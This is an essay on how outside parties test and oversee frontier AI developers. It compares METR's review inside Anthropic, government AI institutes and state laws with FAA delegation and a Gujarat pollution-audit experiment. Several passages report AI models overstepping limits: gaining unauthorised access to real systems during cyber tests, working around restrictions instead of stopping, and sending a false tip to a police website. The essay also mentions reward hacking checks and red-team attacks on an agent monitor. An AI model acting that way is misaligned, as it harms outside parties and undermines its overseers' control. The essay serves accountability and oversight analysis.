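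Developers usually call the safety documentation for a model a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, describes tests under the company's safety framework and usage policy, checks for "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the task properly), and an assessment of whether the models might act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports, in which it argues for its assessment of how dangerous its models are. Developers normally publish the system card when they release the model, so outsiders can criticise the release decision but not influence it.

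### Why "self-certification" is too generous

An OpenAI evaluator and a unit member at Boeing both check their own employer's product, but the unit member does so under authority from the FAA, which can take it away, and applies rules that the FAA wrote. OpenAI's evaluators need no authority from anyone, and they apply thresholds that OpenAI wrote.

The FAA approves new members of Boeing's unit, but no government checks the people an AI developer appoints to judge its safeguards, so a company could give the job to someone whose bonus depends on the launch date. The FAA must also audit the unit, while no American law in force requires an audit of an AI developer's tests.

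People often call this arrangement self-certification, a label that the FAA rejected for its own system of delegation. American car makers do certify their own products. They declare that each car meets federal safety standards, without waiting for approval, and have to answer for a false declaration. The government can buy cars, test them and order a recall. An AI developer in the United States has no such standards to certify against, so "self-assessment" is a more accurate name.

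Developers can fairly reply that no government has offered them a standard. The label fits better in the EU, where the law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Many of those developers have also agreed to explain to officials before release why the remaining risks are acceptable.

### METR inside Anthropic

The nonprofit METR tests some AI models before release. In September 2026 it published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. A month later it reported that three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents had revealed several new vulnerabilities. That autumn it also examined something closer to a company's financial records.

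METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, the company may have less time with each new model to notice a problem before a stronger one arrives. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

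Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

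The published benchmark analysis supports the headline figure only loosely, because at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration. METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that readers cannot see. Its view that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration is even less certain, and METR itself called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may speed up by less, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still wait a week for the result.

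### The August report and the redactions

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had substantially sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

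The public sentence was consistent with all of this, but most readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told them more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

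Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its position had moved towards METR's within about three months, although its reasons were partly different.

Anthropic showed METR the private report and let it publish an unwelcome comparison, whereas Boeing did not share its revised hazard assessment for the 737 MAX with the FAA. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other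 AI developers".

The reason given for the redactions is believable, since a description of what makes research go faster would be valuable to a rival. But the same reason could be used to withhold an embarrassing fact, and readers can't check which kind of information is missing. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

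METR has sometimes accepted secrecy. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. But in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small and vaguely worded staff survey. This record is good evidence that METR reaches its own conclusions, but much weaker evidence that outside review works in general, because Anthropic invited METR's review and other developers have allowed less.

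Anthropic has since widened the arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An FAA engineer also sees trade secrets that the public never reads, but the FAA, unlike METR, can act on them.

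### When a developer reports its own accidents

Outsiders learn about some failures in developers' testing from the developers themselves. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests before release. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

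In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the models had stayed within the exercises they were given and had sometimes tried to stop. But it also reported that when its researchers edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, despite acknowledging a greater possibility of harm.

A second disclosure followed on 9 October, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

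In one of the October cases, a model had sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia in July. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". UK AISI's monitoring caught its own July incident after three days, though that attack was more conspicuous. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing material that few outsiders could have found, but nobody can tell from voluntary reports how many other incidents a company missed or withheld.

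### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a guide to the new laws (METR, 2026), these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI.

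California thus enforces promises that developers write for themselves. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to qualify. The law gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. The advocacy group ARI doubts that the state would notice many breaches, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. SB 53 does protect employees who report a serious danger, which matters more in a system without auditors.

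SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and models that deceptively undermine their developer's controls. The false police tip would probably not have qualified, so even full compliance might not have shortened the delay.

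| Law | In force | Usual deadline for incident reports | Outside check on the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly audit of procedures |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators for most new models |

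New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. The state opened a registration website for large developers on 10 November 2026, and the public will not be able to get the incident reports under the state's records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act a week later.

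Illinois comes closest to an audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the auditor checks only whether the developer wrote its framework, followed it and published the required reports. An auditor could find that a company had done everything it promised without determining whether its models were safe. By contrast, a unit member who approves an airliner's seat fitting has to decide whether the fitting is strong enough.

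In the EU, the AI Act makes the duties binding, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Companies that have not, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Before putting a model on the European market, signatories send the Commission a report justifying the risks they have accepted. They should also engage independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed.

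The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days of access. UK AISI began its hardest test of GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before OpenAI published its safety documentation, though the institute may have had the model for longer.

Supporters of the state laws think disclosure is the right place to begin. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. But the US government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Disclosure makes broken promises easier to spot, but someone outside the company still has to be able to tell whether a published test result is true.

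### Licensed evaluators

Governments could license private organisations to do this work. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed an ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators that could achieve them, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one. A regulator that did its job badly would lose its licence. In 2025 a Californian bill, SB 813, proposed a milder scheme in which state-approved private bodies could certify models, giving their developers some protection from lawsuits. It did not pass that year.

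Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, whose leaked draft bill takes the opposite approach. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that evaluators would need no licence under the draft. This has some merit, because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and officials who set licensing requirements for such a young field might entrench the wrong methods or keep out a new evaluator as capable as METR. Anthropic has published its own criteria, including that evaluators should have expertise and hold no shares in the company they evaluate, but it also decides who meets them. Under the same arrangement, a less scrupulous developer could choose an evaluator for its leniency.

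A licence would exclude incompetent evaluators, and perhaps dishonest ones once they were caught. A developer could still look for the most lenient of those that remained. Clark and Hadfield's scheme has the same problem, because each company would choose its own regulator and the government would have to notice if regulators began competing to be lenient.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

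The best evidence on this comes from audits of factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required these plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution board. The board had to approve the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

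The researchers left 240 plants under these rules and randomly selected the other 233 for new ones. For the second group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

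The plants then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mostly from the worst polluters. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Random assignment, for example, might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

Official approval had not kept the auditors honest, which is evidence against relying on a licence alone. The result also suggests a gap in the Illinois law. Banning fees that depend on the findings does not help much if the auditor hopes the client will hire it again next year.

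### How far pollution audits resemble AI evaluation

METR only partly fits the Gujarat pattern. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, only free use of AI models for the work, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. No one has shown that it or any other AI evaluator falsified a result. But Anthropic chose METR and could have ended its access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if the developer doesn't pay it, and paying METR from a central fund would not remove that reason.

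Repeat measurements would also be harder to arrange for AI models than for chimneys, where a technician can return with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team could rerun a cyber test to check whether the first team had reported the score correctly, as long as the developer kept the same version of the model available. It could not check a judgement such as METR's 80% by rerunning a test, because that figure depended on how experienced people weighed conflicting evidence.

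Random assignment works best with many auditors who can do roughly the same job. AI has only a few capable evaluators, with different specialities, and a developer may reasonably hesitate to show its secrets to one it did not choose. In 2026 attackers stole a login key for public models from METR and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A government could still list the evaluators with adequate security and pick one for each model, without giving the developer a veto.

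The fall in pollution is probably the least transferable result. In Gujarat, a board could punish a plant if an auditor truthfully reported its pollution. An American AI developer that receives an honest but damaging evaluation can usually release the model anyway, as long as it describes the evaluation accurately and follows its own framework. Changing who pays the evaluator might therefore make published results more reliable without making any model safer.

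## Staffing government test teams and keeping them independent

The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when the factories stopped choosing and paying them. Government testers start with that advantage, because Boeing does not pay the FAA's test pilots and OpenAI does not pay UK AISI's evaluators. But a test team also needs enough people to examine the evidence, and enough skill to argue with the company's best engineers. It needs a budget the company cannot cut when the team finds something wrong, and managers who do not punish the team for reporting it.

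### One supervisor for 33 unit members

At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, roughly 45 FAA employees supervised the approximately 1,500 unit members of Boeing's ODA, or about one employee for every 33 members. If each employee worked 1,700 hours a year and did nothing but check unit members' work, they could spend about 51 hours a year on each member, or about an hour a week.

The office could therefore check only a sample of Boeing's decisions, but the ratio does not show that the sample was too small. Delegation is supposed to produce a high ratio, and many unit members did routine work such as comparing parts with drawings. The FAA also had engineers and test pilots in other offices working on the MAX. And the ratio would have fallen to 22 to one, with no better supervision, if Boeing had lost 500 unit members and the FAA had hired nobody.

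The FAA might have missed the danger of MCAS even with a better ratio, because the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not know that the software had changed. A more useful figure would be the number of FAA specialists in flight controls and human factors who understood the design well enough to challenge it.

In 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no effective way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee ODAs. After the crashes, Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain engineers, inspectors and other specialists. At $200,000 per person, including overheads, that would pay for about 135 people, though Congress still had to appropriate the money each year.

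The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs and oversees manufacturers, has had around 1,300 to 1,500 employees in recent years. It probably has only dozens of test pilots, so a few retirements could leave it with too few pilots qualified for a particular kind of test.

### People and money at the AI institutes

Neither AI institute supervises delegated staff, so they have no equivalent ratio. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that UK AISI has "over a hundred" technical experts. He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament's earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

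A hundred experts may be enough to test one model but not several at once. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. If a third of UK AISI's experts worked on cyberattacks and all three models had been submitted for testing together, about 11 people would have been available to test each one. Automated tests ease the shortage, but people still have to read the records and work out why a model failed.

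The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News. At $250,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In six months, METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic, raised commitments worth seven times the centre's annual funding.

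The gap is likely to widen. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for UK AISI, roughly two years' spending at the rate implied by AP's comparison. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. A company has some reason to want a competent federal tester, since a good result from one would reassure customers, and the request suggests that OpenAI does not think a weak tester serves its interests.

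Sharing tools also helps test teams stretch their budgets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the free evaluation software that UK AISI developed. This lets a small team spend its time on the tests themselves, though it still needs experts to judge whether the software is measuring the right thing.

### Pay and the way back to industry

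UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The Star reports that many employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. That maximum is about a tenth of even a $2 million package. The FAA also competes with manufacturers for engineers and pilots, but the pay gap is almost certainly much smaller.

The institute has still recruited well, including from OpenAI, Google and the British intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. People may accept lower pay because they think the work matters, or because the institute lets them test models from several competing companies.

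Some employees of government AI institutes call their time there a "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave. Their most likely next employers include the companies whose models they test, and an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year may hesitate to embarrass it. But someone who has worked at an AI company knows where its tests are likely to be weak, and a company might be keen to hire an evaluator who had found a serious fault.

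American aviation law deals with this risk by restricting what former officials can do. For two years after FAA staff leave the agency, a manufacturer whose products they were responsible for certifying may not employ them to represent it before the FAA, but may employ them in other roles. A similar rule for AI evaluators would stop them from negotiating with their former colleagues over a test. A complete two-year ban on joining a developer would probably be a mistake, because many recruits would refuse to give up two years of their careers in such a fast-moving field.

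Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion. At that valuation, £10,000 invested at the start of 2023 would be worth £2.25 million, ignoring the effect of new shares. Hogarth was right to sell, and an institute that wants experienced people from industry will have to ask others to make the same sacrifice.

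### The US centre moves closer to the White House

In November 2026 AP reported that officials at the US centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worried that the administration might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

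A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information of a more formal plan. Three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before that, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross's office also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI.

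A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. This is a reasonable aim, because a warning about a dangerous model is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it. Some people also told AP that the move might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions, but said in a statement that President Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

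Neither report describes a case in which the White House changed a finding. The concern is that outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Kratsios and Cairncross had reportedly been involved for about four months by then, but that does not show they were responsible. The centre was also short of leadership. Its director lost the job in April within days of getting it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, has been acting director since then.

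A permanent director with a fixed term might be better able to defend an unwelcome result. The FAA administrator has a five-year term set by law, though a president can still pressure or remove the administrator. The FAA's published rules provide further protection, because an administrator who wanted to favour a manufacturer would have to explain how its aircraft met them. CAISI has no pass mark, so a superior could soften its conclusions without contradicting any rule.

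### Goodwill and gifts in Britain

Companies can pressure UK AISI by refusing to provide their next model for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in Parliament, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but by December the business secretary had rejected compulsory testing before release.

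There is no good evidence that a developer has withheld a model from UK AISI to punish it for a bad result. The institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and developers kept giving it access. But the possibility of losing access might still influence how bluntly an evaluator writes a report. An FAA engineer has less reason to worry, because Boeing will need the agency's approval again whatever the engineer writes.

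The British government also wants other things from the same companies. It has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on AI opportunities. HM Treasury announced, in the same package as the extra money for UK AISI, that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that to provide. The lab is separate from the institute, so the credits do not pay for tests of the companies' models, but they give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

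### A public appointee joins Anthropic

On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research, and had accepted a senior job at Anthropic. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah described the Anthropic job as a global lobbying role and called his plan to keep both positions "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage.

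Clifford's case shows how the government handles people with ties to both sides, though he did not run UK AISI and nobody alleged that he had influenced its tests. ARIA's work may also overlap with the institute's, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the two to develop a research programme together.

McDonald (2026), the science minister's reply, says that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. Anthropic made its announcement on 2 September, and Clifford resigned four days later, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work. The government let him stay until 6 November under stricter conditions, including fortnightly reports to the department and a ban on new partnerships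 between ARIA and Anthropic.

These are sensible precautions, but they depend heavily on Clifford recognising when a discussion might help his new employer. McDonald did not identify any conflict too serious for such safeguards, although he asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process. The government had considered the conflict manageable for about a month before the public learned of it, and the arrangement ended four days later.

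Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, also became an adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job, and described his personal dealings with the company as limited. That answers the accusation that the job rewarded past favours, but current officials may still see a job at a developer as a normal next step.

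### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

Pressure can also come from inside the agency. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX described two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In one, specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables because they thought fragments from a bursting engine might cut them, but managers accepted the existing design.

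In the other case, Boeing removed copper foil that helped protect the 787's wing from lightning, and built about 40 aircraft without it before the FAA approved the change. FAA specialists objected, but managers approved it after Boeing appealed. Boeing argued that other features made both designs safe. Neither design played a part in the MAX crashes.

A manager can overrule a specialist without giving in to the company. Specialists can disagree, and one who worries about a very unlikely failure may ask for an expensive change that does little for safety. But these cases, together with the FAA managers' agreements that Boeing's expert panel later heard about, suggest that hiring more specialists is not enough, and that someone with a good technical argument also needs a way to make a manager answer it.

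In 2020 Congress removed one bad incentive by prohibiting the FAA from giving employees bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. Another safeguard would be to require any manager who overrules a specialist to sign a written technical explanation and send it to someone outside the project. This would add very little work, and a manager with a good reason should be able to explain it easily.

### Charging the companies

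EASA charges applicants for certification work. A government could fund AI testing the same way, and the sums would be small for the largest developers. Five of them have agreements with the US centre. If each paid $20 million a year, the centre would have ten times its present budget.

Testers might start treating the companies as customers. The Gujarat experiment suggests reducing this risk by collecting fixed fees in a central fund and making sure that neither the tester's budget nor anyone's pay depends on the result. The fees would also have to be compulsory, because a developer that could leave the scheme could cut both the institute's budget and its access to models.

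The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discussed a broader version in July 2026, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body would have a steadier income than a small office in the Commerce Department and more distance from the White House. But if the industry had much say over its board, companies would be both funding and governing their own supervisor. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

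### Paying specialists more

Higher pay would help most with people who want to work for the government but cannot afford to. Matching company salaries is unrealistic, because twenty people on $2 million each would cost $40 million a year, four times the US centre's whole budget. But a salary of $300,000 or $400,000 might keep an experienced evaluator for another two years, which would help a team a lot when it has to understand each new generation of models.

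The FAA's experience is a reason not to expect too much from flexible pay. Congress let the agency set up its own pay system in 1996, outside most civil service rules, and it still lost experienced people from its oversight of Boeing. Better pay also doesn't stop managers from ignoring a specialist's findings.

### Separating the institute from a regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that UK AISI depends on, and to leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government. Under this arrangement, the institute would supply evidence and someone else would decide whether to stop a release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly argues that UK AISI should become an independent technical body without regulatory powers.

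A developer may be more willing to show unfinished work to researchers than to officials who can fine it. Researchers can also correct a flawed test more easily if no legal decision depends on it. Aviation has a partial precedent in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and publishes recommendations but leaves regulation to the FAA. The board can criticise the FAA freely because it has no certification decisions of its own to defend, whereas the NSA both writes its AI benchmark and applies it.

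The drawback is that few people in Britain can do this work. A new regulator would have to hire some of them away from the institute or rely on the institute's judgement. Separation would work best if the regulator had a few strong specialists of its own and a legal right to the institute's results. Developers would then know that a bad result might reach the regulator, so the institute would lose some of their goodwill. Parliament would need to give the institute a right of access at the same time.

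### A duty to publish

A test institute that is independent of companies and ministers should still answer to Parliament. In September 2026 the same Commons committee (Business and Trade Committee, 2026) complained that UK AISI had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting. The institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away. This may have been just poor planning, but MPs cannot judge whether an institute is under pressure if they cannot question its staff.

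A legal duty to publish would help with most of the threats described here, and it would cost less than new staff. The law could require the institute to release a summary within, say, 30 days of finishing a test. The institute could leave out details that would help an attacker, but a minister or official who wanted to withhold the whole summary would have to give Parliament or Congress a written reason. Under such a law, Congress would have received an explanation when the American centre stopped publishing, instead of having to ask for one.
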